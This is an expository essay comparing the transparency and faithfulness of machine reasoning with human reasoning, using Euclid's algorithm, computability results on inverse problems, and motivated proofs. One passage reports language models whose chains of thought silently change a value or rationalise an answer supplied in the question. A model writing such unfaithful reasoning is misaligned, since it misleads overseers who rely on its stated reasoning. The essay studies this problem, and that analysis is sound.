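# Transparency and Faithfulness of Machine Reasoning, Compared with Human Reasoning

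## What it means for a machine's steps to be transparent and faithful

A system is transparent when someone can inspect and retrace the steps and factors that determine its answer. Writers use "faithful" in two senses. Steps can be faithful to the problem, meaning that each is a valid move towards solving it, or faithful to the machine, meaning that they describe what caused its answer. People expected transparency and faithfulness of each other long before they expected them of machines. Teachers, for example, ask pupils to show their working, and mathematicians do not accept a theorem on its author's word.

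The demands are harder to meet now that so much computation comes from programs that nobody wrote line by line. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who can keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some called it "a nightmare" to hand the sorting to a program that could not show why it kept one collision and dropped another. Doctors often decline to use diagnostic programs for the same reason, even ones shown to reduce error.

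### Algorithms, learned systems and traces

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that solves every instance of a stated problem. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, Donald Knuth lists five features of an algorithm. It stops after finitely many steps; each step has one precise meaning; it takes inputs (possibly none); it produces outputs that have a specified relation to the inputs; and its operations are simple enough for a person to do exactly with pencil and paper. A recipe has most of these features but lacks precision, since "add a dash of salt" leaves the cook to decide how much and where. Knuth also separates an algorithm's actions from its author's comments, which are there only to help the reader. So even in the simplest case, text can describe a computation well or badly without affecting it.

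A learned system is a program, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from data instead of from a person's instructions. The perceptron of 1958, an ancestor of today's networks, is a simple example. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and outputs one if the total passes a threshold and zero otherwise. A modern network arranges many such units in layers, mostly with smoother rules in place of the threshold, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. To set the weights, a training program measures the network's error on examples, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats.

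People wrote the training program, and Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first course often have to write one themselves. But nobody wrote the procedure that the finished weights carry out. This procedure consists of exact arithmetic and it stops, so it has most of Knuth's features of an algorithm. However, there is no general assurance that its outputs will have the required relation to its inputs in every case, including cases unlike the training examples. Creel puts quotation marks around "algorithm" when using the word for what a network has learned.

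A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Most leading models now write out some reasoning before they answer. The intermediate steps that any machine records before its answer are called a trace, and a trace that a language model writes in ordinary language is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model writes that the third side is the square root of 169, which is 13, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

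Every token becomes input for the next, so the written 13 can help produce the 30. But the network also performs a long computation between one token and the next that leaves no text, and the answer may come from that computation instead.

### Four programs that answer 6

A much older calculation separates the properties cleanly. *Proposition 2* of Book VII of Euclid's *Elements* finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both, by subtracting the smaller from the larger over and over. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. For 48 and 18 it runs:

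48 = 2 × 18 + 12
18 = 1 × 12 + 6
12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The last remainder before zero, 6, is the answer. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 48 − 2 × 18, which is 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. The pair (48, 18) therefore has the same common divisors as (18, 12), and the same reasoning applies to the next line. The remainders shrink every time, so the process must end.

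Now imagine four programs, all of which answer 6.

| Program | What it does | What it prints | Faithful to the task? | Faithful to the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid | Divides and keeps remainders | The three lines above | Yes | Yes |
| Look-up | Finds 6 in a stored table | The same three lines | Yes | No |
| Misprint | Runs Euclid's algorithm | The same, except that the second line reads 18 = 1 × 12 + 4 | Not in the second line | Not in the second line |
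| Lucky rule | Subtracts, then divides by 5 | 48 − 18 = 30, 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | No | Yes |

The Euclid program and the look-up program produce identical output, so reading it cannot show which program produced it. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to one step or internal state to see whether the answer changes, can distinguish them. Suppose an engineer halts the Euclid program after its first division and overwrites the stored 12 with an 8. The program then computes 18 = 2 × 8 + 2 and 8 = 4 × 2 + 0, and answers 2. The look-up program has no working remainder to overwrite. If the engineer changes the 12 in its stored text, the answer is still 6.

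A reader who relied on the misprinting program's second line would go on to divide 12 by 4 and end with 4. The program ends with 6 because the number in its memory was right and only the printed one was wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in a language model, whose chain of thought gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without mentioning the change. They also report models that start from an answer supplied in the question and write a derivation to fit it, which is close to what the look-up program does.

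The lucky rule shows that a faithful record of steps can still be a worthless argument for the answer. Dividing by 5 has nothing to do with finding common divisors, and for 20 and 10 the rule gives 2, when the greatest common divisor is 10. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes accurately describing a model's decision process from giving true grounds for solving the task.

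It is also hard to decide how detailed a description has to be, a difficulty the table does not show. Suppose a program follows Euclid's original method and subtracts 18 from 48 twice, but prints "48 = 2 × 18 + 12". The program never performed a division, but most people would still accept the line, since it gives the right remainder and lets a reader predict correctly what would follow if someone changed that remainder. Causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when such a description is acceptable. Roughly, it requires a simpler description of a system to predict correctly what happens under interventions.

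### Why convincing is not enough

All three lines of the look-up program are also plausible, or convincing to a reader, whether or not they are faithful in either sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned that researchers were confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than an obviously poor one.

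Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing whether it is faithful to the model. Anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect how the system decided.

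The field had no agreed formal definition of faithfulness to use in place of opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They reported this assumption without defending it, and the Euclid example shows that it is not true in general. Over any finite range of numbers, a large enough table gives exactly the same answers as Euclid's algorithm. A test built on the assumption would penalize an explainer for distinguishing the two programs, even though a faithful explainer should do so.

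They also concluded that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a process, so it loses information and will differ from the process on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". That seems right for a short account of a large network. It is less convincing for small programs, where a complete record of the steps fits on a page and one wrong line is an error.

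### Algorithm, code and run

A trace is something a machine hands over. Transparency depends on what people can find out about the system, with or without a trace. The look-up program prints a misleading one, yet a programmer who opens the file will see the table within a minute. Creel divides this kind of knowledge into three:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. For the Euclid program, that means knowing the rule of dividing and keeping remainders.
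- Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises the algorithm. Two programmers can write Euclid's algorithm in ways that look nothing alike.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data.

Each can fail while the others look sound. Climate models accumulate local fixes that work for no principled reason, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages found coding errors unknown to their community. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 8 is 1000, so one flipped bit could change 12 to 8, as the engineer did deliberately above, and the Euclid program would answer 2 even though its algorithm and code were correct.

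A trained network lacks functional transparency. People can know how training works without knowing what rule the finished network uses to turn an image into a label. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledged that the company's developers did not understand how its models do most of what they do.

Structural transparency is in dispute. Creel accepts that someone can trace how every unit in a small network responds to an input, and in that limited sense know how the code works. Duede and Davey hold that a network whose algorithm is opaque is also opaque at the level of the code, because nobody can take in its weights as a whole, even though they are open to inspection. The definition of structural transparency supports their view, because it is hard to see how anyone could know how code realises an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. Accepting this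 means giving up Creel's claim that the three kinds of transparency are fully independent.

A network does best on run transparency because an engineer can log every number in a run, though the log may still omit what matters. When Google researchers had an image classifier generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells had forearms and biceps attached, probably because the training photographs seldom showed dumbbells without arms. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed a fact about the data.

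*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's intermediate states, and algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in repeated passes, carrying both words and strings of numbers from each pass to the next. The paper measures the longest chain of computation that runs without passing through a readable state. Compared with the chain in a similar model that writes one token at a time, DiffusionGemma's is up to 28.6 times as long if the material carried between passes counts as unreadable, and 1.1 times as long if it counts as readable.

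Engels and colleagues tested which was closer to the truth by cutting the numerical part down to the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did as well on benchmarks as before. Reconstructing the process remained harder, because any word in the block can change at any pass. The gap between 28.6 and 1.1 comes entirely from what is counted as readable, which supports the remark in *LLM-FACETS* (2026) that transparency is always for a particular audience.

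### Rival principles

The question has three parts: which of these properties anyone can state precisely enough to require, whether people have them, and whether learned systems can have them. The second part matters because human reasoning can be opaque too. Duede and Davey take from the philosopher Tyler Burge the case of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. A long record of being right gives others good reason to believe the genius, but Duede and Davey hold that it does not give them mathematical knowledge. They judge an opaque network in the same way.

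There is no generally accepted principle of transparency. One proposal defines it through computability, the theory of what step-by-step procedures can do. Another requires steps that a person can follow. A third requires only a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the result however the machine found it. For example, if a machine reports that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the certificate could be the equation 6 = 3 × 18 − 48. The equation shows that every common divisor of 48 and 18 also divides 6. Since 6 divides both numbers, it must be the greatest.

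Causal principles concern only the process that produces the answer. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, which they break down into four conditions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) work on self-driving cars. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, they accept that such a standard needs interventions and is generally impractical to train for directly. They instead check whether the parts of a trace agree: the description of the scene with the camera image, the justification with the description, and the manoeuvre with the justification. Under their assumptions, a causally faithful system always passes this check, but a system that chooses its action some other way and writes a consistent explanation alongside can also pass. The look-up program passes this kind of check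 but fails the causal test. It could store the equation 6 = 3 × 18 − 48 as easily as it stores the 6, so its three lines can agree with one another and with the answer without being used to compute it.

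## Transparency defined through computability

The principle based on computability began as an attempt to define a legal demand exactly. *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) takes three requirements from the debate over regulating artificial intelligence. Algorithmic transparency means that the factors determining a result are visible to the legislator, the operator, the user and anyone else affected. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is responsible for the harm when a decision goes wrong. A right to explanation entitles an affected person to know every relevant factor and its value in their case.

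They treat transparency as the basis for explanation and for assigning responsibility. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. An explanation would list the factors and their values, so the bank cannot explain the refusal if it cannot identify the factors. A court also needs to know what produced the refusal before it can decide whether the bank, the programmer or the maker of the computer was at fault, though knowing the cause does not by itself settle that question.

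Boche and colleagues formalize the demand for transparency by describing a problem as a function f from one list of real numbers to another. They stipulate that the inputs of f are all the factors that ought to matter. An implementation is transparent if putting the algorithm on a particular kind of machine does not change the function. Anything other than these inputs that changes the answer is an unlisted factor, which nobody would think to disclose. They worry most about how the machine represents numbers.

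### Real numbers as sequences of fractions

Their model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite set of rules. By the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, it can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. It handles fractions exactly, but it cannot hold all the digits of a number such as π. It represents such a number by a sequence of fractions r₀, r₁, r₂, …, in which each term rₖ lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the number. For π, the fraction 22/7 is close enough to serve as every term up to r₉, but later terms require closer fractions.

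A real number is computable if some program can approximate it to any desired precision. The numbers π and √2 are computable, but most real numbers are not, because there are too many of them to number one after another, as programs can be.

Every computable number has many such sequences, which Boche and colleagues call its representations. Both of these represent 0:

0, 0, 0, 0, …

1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …

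The second sequence qualifies because its term 2⁻ᵏ is exactly 2⁻ᵏ away from 0. An implementation on a Turing machine is transparent if any two representations of the same input lead to outputs that represent the same result, even if the output sequences differ term by term. For example, a program can double a number by replacing each term with twice the next term. Given either of the two sequences above, it returns that sequence unchanged, so both outputs represent 0, the correct result. If the function contains constants, as ax + b does, the result also must not depend on how the machine represents a and b.

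A program could report whether a number is positive, negative or zero by checking the term r₁₀. For the constant sequence, r₁₀ is 0 and the program outputs "zero". For the other sequence, r₁₀ is 1/1024 and the program outputs "positive". Both sequences represent the same number, so the implementation is not transparent.

A safer program could read terms until some rₖ is greater than 2⁻ᵏ, which proves the number positive, or less than −2⁻ᵏ, which proves it negative. This program never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever if the number is 0. No program can decide in every case whether the number is positive, negative or zero. Suppose a program answers "zero" for the sequence of all zeros. It must do so after reading finitely many terms, say up to r_K. But a sequence that has the same zeros up to r_K and then switches to 2⁻ᴷ is a valid representation of the positive number 2⁻ᴷ, and the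 program will answer "zero" for that number too.

A function f is computable if a single Turing machine turns every representation of every input x into a representation of f(x). Doubling is computable, but the sign function is not, because it jumps at 0 and a computable function has no jumps.

### The theorem and how much it adds

Boche and colleagues' central theorem is that an algorithm computing f has a transparent implementation on some Turing machine exactly when f is computable.

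If f is computable, some machine turns each representation of x into a representation of f(x). Two representations of the same x then give two sequences that both represent f(x), as transparency requires. Conversely, a machine that is not transparent gives outputs for some x that do not represent the same number. At least one of these outputs is wrong, so the machine does not compute f. If f is not computable, every program fails on some representation of some input.

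The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definitions. The second half implies that any program that correctly computes f is transparent. The converse does not hold, since a program that ignores its input and always prints 0 is also transparent. This notion of transparency is very different from the ordinary one, under which a program can be right every time and still be opaque.

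The definition can exclude a program only when the problem involves continuous quantities. Programs for the greatest common divisor take whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly, so there are no competing representations of an input that could give different results. The definition therefore does not distinguish Euclid's algorithm from the look-up table that prints Euclid's steps without performing them, since both satisfy it. A language model also satisfies it once its random choices are fixed, because its input is a finite string of tokens.

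### Machines that handle real numbers exactly

The answer to the same question is different for another kind of machine. In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale described an idealised computer that stores any real number as a single item and adds, multiplies and compares such numbers exactly. A program for a Blum-Shub-Smale machine is a finite flow chart of these operations. Each number has only one representation, the number itself, so nothing can vary between representations. The parallel theorem is that a transparent implementation exists on such a machine exactly when the machine can compute f.

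The exact machine can compute the sign function with two comparisons, but it cannot compute some functions that a Turing machine can. Between comparisons it can only do arithmetic, and no finite amount of arithmetic gives the square root of every number. A Turing machine can approximate square roots to any desired precision. It can also compute logarithms and trigonometric functions, which the exact machine cannot. Boche and colleagues count this against the exact machine as a model of any practical computer.

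### Reconstructing an image from too few measurements

They apply the framework to inverse problems, which involve recovering an object from indirect measurements. For example, a medical scanner produces measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the image as a list of N pixel values, A is a matrix that describes how the scanner combines those values into m measurements, and e is noise. Measurements take time and money, so m is usually smaller than N and many images fit the data.

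Engineers choose among these images by favouring ones in which few values differ from zero. A method called basis pursuit takes the image with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the data to within ε:

minimise ‖x‖₁ subject to ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε

Square-root lasso combines the two aims in one score, with a number λ that sets their relative weight:

minimise λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, proved that no Turing machine can solve basis pursuit or lasso for every A and y of a given size. The theorem holds whenever N is at least 2 and m is less than N, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1/4 and any fixed rational λ between 0 and 5/4. Any computable approximation has a worst-case error of at least 1/4 for basis pursuit and 1/8 for lasso, even when the inputs are bounded. For a slightly narrower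 range of λ, the worst-case error is still at least 1/10 on some sets of inputs that are all well conditioned by the standard measures, so the failure is not limited to problems whose solutions are unusually sensitive to small errors.

An example with two pixels and one measurement shows the difficulty. Let y = 1, ε = 0.2 and A = (1 + d, 1), where d is a small positive number. The image must produce a predicted measurement of at least 0.8. The first pixel has slightly more weight than the second, so the image with the smallest total pixel value is (0.8/(1 + d), 0). If A is (1, 1 + d) instead, the solution is (0, 0.8/(1 + d)). Swapping the entries of A therefore moves the entire value from one pixel to the other, however small d is. At d = 0, every way of dividing 0.8 between the pixels is equally good.

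A solver therefore has to find out which of two numbers is larger, so it has the same problem as the sign program. If it receives A = (1, 1) as two constant sequences, it must settle on an approximate image after reading finitely many terms, say up to number K, where K can be arbitrarily large. Those terms are also valid approximations to (1 + 2⁻ᴷ, 1) and to (1, 1 + 2⁻ᴷ). The correct images for these matrices are more than one unit apart, so the solver is wrong by more than half a unit on at least one of them.

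The published proof covers an even weaker idea of computation, on which a function only has to turn computable sequences of inputs into computable sequences of outputs. It works by hiding an undecidable question inside the matrices. One such question is whether a given computer program ever stops. Running the program will confirm that it stops, if it does, but no general method can establish in every case that a program never will. With the two-pixel matrices, the argument goes as follows:

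1. Suppose a computable solver exists. Whatever image it gives for (1, 1), that image is far from the solutions for (1 + d, 1) or from the solutions for (1, 1 + d). Say it is the former.
2. For each n, build a matrix by running program number n. While the program is still running after j steps, use 1 + 2⁻ʲ as the approximation to the first entry. If the program stops at step t, fix the entry at 1 + 2⁻ᵗ. If it never stops, the entry is exactly 1. The second entry is always 1. A computer can approximate this matrix as closely as required by running the program for long enough.
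3. Apply the solver to the matrix and compare the result with its image for (1, 1). If program n never stops, the matrix is (1, 1) and the two images are identical. If it does stop, they differ by more than a known amount.
4. Computing the difference accurately enough would therefore reveal whether program n stops. Since no machine can do this for every n, the solver cannot exist.

The third step relies on the transparency condition. The solver receives the matrix for a program that never stops as a different sequence from the constant one. The images have to agree only because the solver's answer depends on the number and not on the sequence.

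Much of this changes on the exact machine. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, showed that a Blum-Shub-Smale machine can solve basis pursuit for real-valued images, for every A, y and ε of the given dimensions. They rewrite the task as minimizing a polynomial over a region defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. Alfred Tarski's method then removes phrases such as "there exists" from statements about the region. For instance, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which the machine can check with a little arithmetic and one comparison. The procedure always finishes but may be far too slow to use.

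The results depend on details of the formula as well as on the machine:

| Problem | General solver on a Turing machine? | General solver on a Blum-Shub-Smale machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, real numbers | No | Yes |
| Square-root lasso, real numbers | No | Only with an added square-root operation |
| Lasso with the error term squared, real numbers | No | Yes |
| Basis pursuit, complex numbers | No | Only for a polynomial approximation |

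The last row matters in practice because magnetic resonance imaging uses complex numbers. The absolute value of a complex number involves a square root, so Boche and colleagues replace the sum of absolute values with a polynomial close to it. They have no bound on how much the resulting image may differ from the one basis pursuit would have produced.

### Readable programs that fail and unreadable ones that pass

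A trained neural network meets the condition easily. The operations in its layers are all computable, and so are the weights, since a digital computer produced them. The network is therefore a transparent implementation, in the formal sense, of the function it computes. Yet it may have billions of weights, and nobody can tell from them why it refused a loan. Boche and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the condition a "minimum requirement" for algorithmic transparency, and they expect a black-box network to need further analysis.

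Even calling the condition a "minimum" needs qualifying, because a program can fail it and still be easy to inspect. The program that judges a number's sign by its term r₁₀ is a line or two long. Anyone can read it, see which term decided the case and explain why the two sequences for 0 gave different answers. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for inspection. It is necessary for a stricter demand, that nothing outside the stated problem should affect the answer. This demand is sensible, since a diagnosis should not change because two hospitals store the same measurement differently, but it has more to do with treating like cases alike than with disclosing reasons.

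The demand also assumes that somebody can state the problem as a function. Boche and colleagues concede that in deep learning the function and some of the factors that determine it are often unknown. When people have to decide with incomplete information, there may be no clear right answer for a function to give. Many decisions for which people want a right to explanation, such as who should get a loan, are of this kind.

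The imaging theorem concerns single methods that work for every matrix of a given size, including any training procedure that would reliably produce the right network for each matrix. It does not apply to running a finished network, so it does not evaluate the networks that hospitals use. It also leaves open whether a digital computer can solve the problem for one particular scanner, whose matrix is fixed in advance.

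The theorem's standard of error is also severe. In the two-pixel example, let d be one millionth. The image (0, 0.8) fits the measurement, and its sum of absolute values exceeds the minimum by less than a millionth. It is practically as good as the exact solution by basis pursuit's own criterion, yet its error under the theorem's standard is more than one unit. A patient might care a great deal which pixel is bright, but this measurement cannot determine that, and an exact computer would choose between the pixels only on the basis of a difference of a millionth in the scanner's matrix. Boche and colleagues attribute the barrier to the combination of inverse problems and Turing machines, but the example suggests that much of it comes from asking for a unique best image when the data do not determine one.

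### Whether anyone could build the exact machine

Boche and colleagues suggest that trustworthy systems for general problems may require moving away from purely digital computing. They point to neuromorphic hardware, which imitates networks of nerve cells and often computes with voltages and currents, which can vary continuously. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a real Blum-Shub-Smale machine, which computes with exact real numbers, can be built, because random noise disturbs every physical process.

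The doubts are serious enough to undo most of the practical advice. Boche and colleagues report earlier work showing that an exact machine given approximate inputs faces the same barrier as a Turing machine. They reply that such a test ignores the exact machine's main strength. This is a fair point about the model, but a scanner's measurements are never exact.

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Analog computers can be modelled by equations that describe how quantities change over time, and on a bounded range of inputs such a model computes exactly the same real functions as a Turing machine. Models that appear to compute more rely on unlimited precision and noise-free constants, and they lose this extra power once the result has to hold under arbitrarily small disturbances. Analog hardware may still save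 time and energy, but on this account no robust version would provide the general image solver that digital computers lack.

Neuromorphic hardware could also make ordinary transparency worse. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) describes neuromorphic chips that keep learning during use, through hardware changes that are hard to record, freeze or reproduce. By contrast, an engineer can copy the weights of a digital network and run it again.

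People would probably fail the test too. Boche and colleagues remark that human intelligence, if viewed as an algorithm, presumably doesn't guarantee correct solutions either, because it is subject to instabilities such as cognitive biases. For example, a doctor would show such a bias by recommending an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it but advising against it when told that 10% die. Boche and colleagues offer no evidence for their brief remark, but there is a firmer argument for the same conclusion. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper, so a person who uses such rules to find a number's sign from successive approximations will also get stuck if the number is 0. The consistent reasoning paradox, a later theorem about machines that must give the same answer to equivalent questions, develops this idea.

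Boche and colleagues accept that a system may succeed without meeting their standard. Self-driving cars might win acceptance by having fewer accidents than human drivers, although disputes over liability could prevent that.

### Classification, warning flags and rounding

The same difficulty arises outside medical imaging. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) studied programs that sort inputs into classes in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*. If one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and another those between 2 and 3, a program can sort them by checking which side of 1.5 a number falls on, because the gap leaves room for approximation. But if two classes come arbitrarily close, no computable function sorts every input correctly. Adding a "none of the above" class is enough to cause this problem, because it fills the gap.

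The paper separates this failure, in which no computable solver exists, from one in which a solver exists but no algorithm can find it from data. The second kind affects training. Under mild conditions on the network's design, for every training algorithm there is some network with computable weights whose function the algorithm cannot recover exactly, whichever examples of the network's behaviour it receives. If a small error is allowed, an algorithm can match the training examples, but the paper points out that a program could also do this by storing them, with no network at all. Guarantees for new inputs near the examples require a limit on the size of the weights.

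Boche and colleagues also prove that a program cannot, in general, warn its users when it is about to fail. They call such a warning an exit flag. For example, the smooth function (2/π) arctan(x) approximates the sign of x to within 0.1 for every x above about 6.3 or below about −6.3, and a program can confirm this for each such x. But no computable function can output "reliable" for exactly those inputs and "unreliable" for all others. They conclude that a robot on digital hardware cannot always detect when it should ask for help.

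A warning can be useful without meeting this standard. Suppose a program reads x to within 0.1, reports "reliable" if the approximation is above 6.5 or below −6.5, and otherwise reports "unsure". It never wrongly reports "reliable". For x = 6.5 its report may depend on which sequence it receives, which breaks the transparency condition but does no harm. The theorem excludes a flag that is both exactly right and independent of representation, but a cautious flag is still possible here.

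The remedy Boche and colleagues examine most closely is quantization, which replaces real numbers with values on a fixed grid, such as numbers with two decimal places. A computer can store and compare these values exactly and can easily find a number's sign. If a network's weights and data are whole numbers, an algorithm can find a network that matches the original exactly on any set of training examples. If the inputs are also bounded, there are finitely many of them, and a program can store the answer for each one, which makes every classifier computable.

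That last argument uses the look-up table again. It proves that a program exists, but for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the table would need about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ entries. Even if someone could build it, the table would satisfy the formal condition, but its users would learn nothing from it about why a picture belongs to a class.

Rounding also changes the problem. Suppose the scanner's true matrix in the two-pixel example is (1.004, 1). Rounded to two decimal places, it becomes (1.00, 1.00), which is a tie. A program that breaks ties in favour of the second pixel then returns (0, 0.80), while the solution to the original problem is about (0.80, 0). The program is exact and consistent on the rounded numbers but gives the wrong pixel for the unrounded ones. Boche and colleagues prove that, when the original problem is not computable, no algorithm can check for every input whether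 rounding has changed the answer by more than some small amount. The rounding step is not transparent either, because 1.005 is the boundary between rounding to 1.00 and rounding to 1.01, and its representations can approach it from either side.

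## Steps that people can follow or learn from

The computability condition does not mention the people who use a program, but two other principles require human understanding. The first, from work on mathematical proofs, allows a machine to take only steps whose origin a reader can see. The second, from work on programs that learn from examples, requires the reader to do better at the task after studying what the machine produced.

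### Motivated proofs

A proof can be correct without showing how anyone thought of it. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, defines a motivated proof as a presentation of a proof that "makes transparent where the ideas come from". He says much of the mathematical literature fails this standard because definitions and intermediate results appear without explanation and become useful only much later. He calls such a step a rabbit out of a hat. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, credit the idea of motivated proof to George Pólya, who wrote about it in 1949.

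A step that puzzles one reader may be obvious to another. *Motivated Proofs* (2019), a philosophical study, allows for this and defines motivation partly by whether mathematicians can identify the task of each step. Gowers wants a definition exact enough to program, but admitted in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (2022) that he did not have one. He wrote that mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, but not on what counts as a convincing explanation of where an idea came from.

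Gowers starts by asking why people can find proofs at all. Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Yet mathematicians regularly find long proofs with few false starts. Gowers infers that the proofs they find have much more structure than logic requires, and he wants programs to exploit this structure. He therefore discourages searching through options that a person would dismiss as silly, even if a computer could check them quickly.

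*Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (Gowers, 2022) describes the basic parts of a program that finds proofs. A problem state is a list of hypotheses, which the program may assume, and targets, which it still has to prove. The program also has a library of definitions and known results. A move turns one state into another, and the new state must imply the old one, so that proving the new targets would be enough. When no targets remain, the chain of states is a proof.

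The outline lists nine basic types of move, including expanding a definition, reasoning forwards from the hypotheses, reasoning backwards from a target, and replacing "every x" with a single arbitrary x. The most important restriction concerns targets of the form "there exists an x with property P". In ordinary logic, anyone can prove such a statement by writing down an x that works, however they found it. Gowers allows the program to insert only a term already present in the problem state. He does not count "insert an x that will solve the problem" as a move, because no simple procedure can carry it out. According to the project's page *Examples of motivated proofs*, the term has to emerge as a "solution", often after other moves have made the problem much simpler.

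### A proof move by move

A set of points is open if, for each point x in the set, there is a positive distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is also in the set. For example, the interval from 0 to 10 without its end points is open, and for the point 9, δ can be 1.

Suppose the task is to prove that if A and B are open, then so is A ∩ B, the set of points in both. In a conventional proof, the writer finds a distance η that works for A and a distance θ that works for B, sets δ to the smaller of the two, and then checks that this choice works. *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2016) describes a program that reaches the same choice without stating it in advance. In the table, "within δ" means "closer than δ".

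| Move | Hypotheses | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B are open | A ∩ B is open |
| Expand the target's definition and take any point x in A ∩ B | A and B are open; x is in A ∩ B | For some δ, every point within δ of x is in A ∩ B |
| Expand "x is in A ∩ B" | A and B are open; x is in A; x is in B | As before |
| Reason forwards, once for A and once for B | Every point within η of x is in A; every point within θ of x is in B | As before |
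| Leave δ undecided and take any point y within δ of x | As before; y is within δ of x | y is in A ∩ B |
| Expand the target | As before | y is in A; y is in B |
| Reason backwards from both targets | y is within δ of x | y is within η of x; y is within θ of x |
| Reason backwards with a library result: if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c | None needed | δ ≤ η; δ ≤ θ |
| Use a library result: the smaller of two positive numbers is positive and no larger than either | None needed | None |

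In the fifth row, the program proceeds as if δ had already been chosen, using a placeholder called a metavariable. Gowers compares a metavariable to the unknown in a quadratic equation, which people solve by rearranging the equation until the solutions become obvious, rather than by guessing a value at the start. By the eighth row, δ only has to be no larger than either η or θ, and the library contains the standard answer to that problem. For example, if A is the interval from 0 to 10, B is the interval from 4 to 20 and x is 5, then η can be 5 and θ can be 1, so δ is 1.

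### A prover that writes as it works

The program ranks its types of move in a fixed order and repeatedly makes the first one that has any effect. Tidying comes first because it closes off no options. Forward reasoning comes before backward reasoning because people prefer not to keep track of a changing target. Expanding a definition usually comes late because it commits the program to a more detailed argument, and creating a metavariable is the last resort. The program never backtracks, so it stops when it runs out of moves. It is meant only for routine problems, defined as those that people solve without consciously backtracking.

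Each type of move has a template for zero or more sentences, such as "since [facts], [deduced fact]". The program fills in the templates in the order it made the moves, and a second pass removes facts that the text has just stated. Like the Euclid program's three lines, the resulting text is faithful to the task and, apart from these omissions, to the computation.

Ganesalingam and Gowers found that they could not add such text to an existing prover. Many provers begin by rewriting every goal in a standard logical form that mathematicians never use. Turning the result back into ordinary mathematics is like recovering a readable program from machine code, because the logical content remains but the structure that readers rely on is gone.

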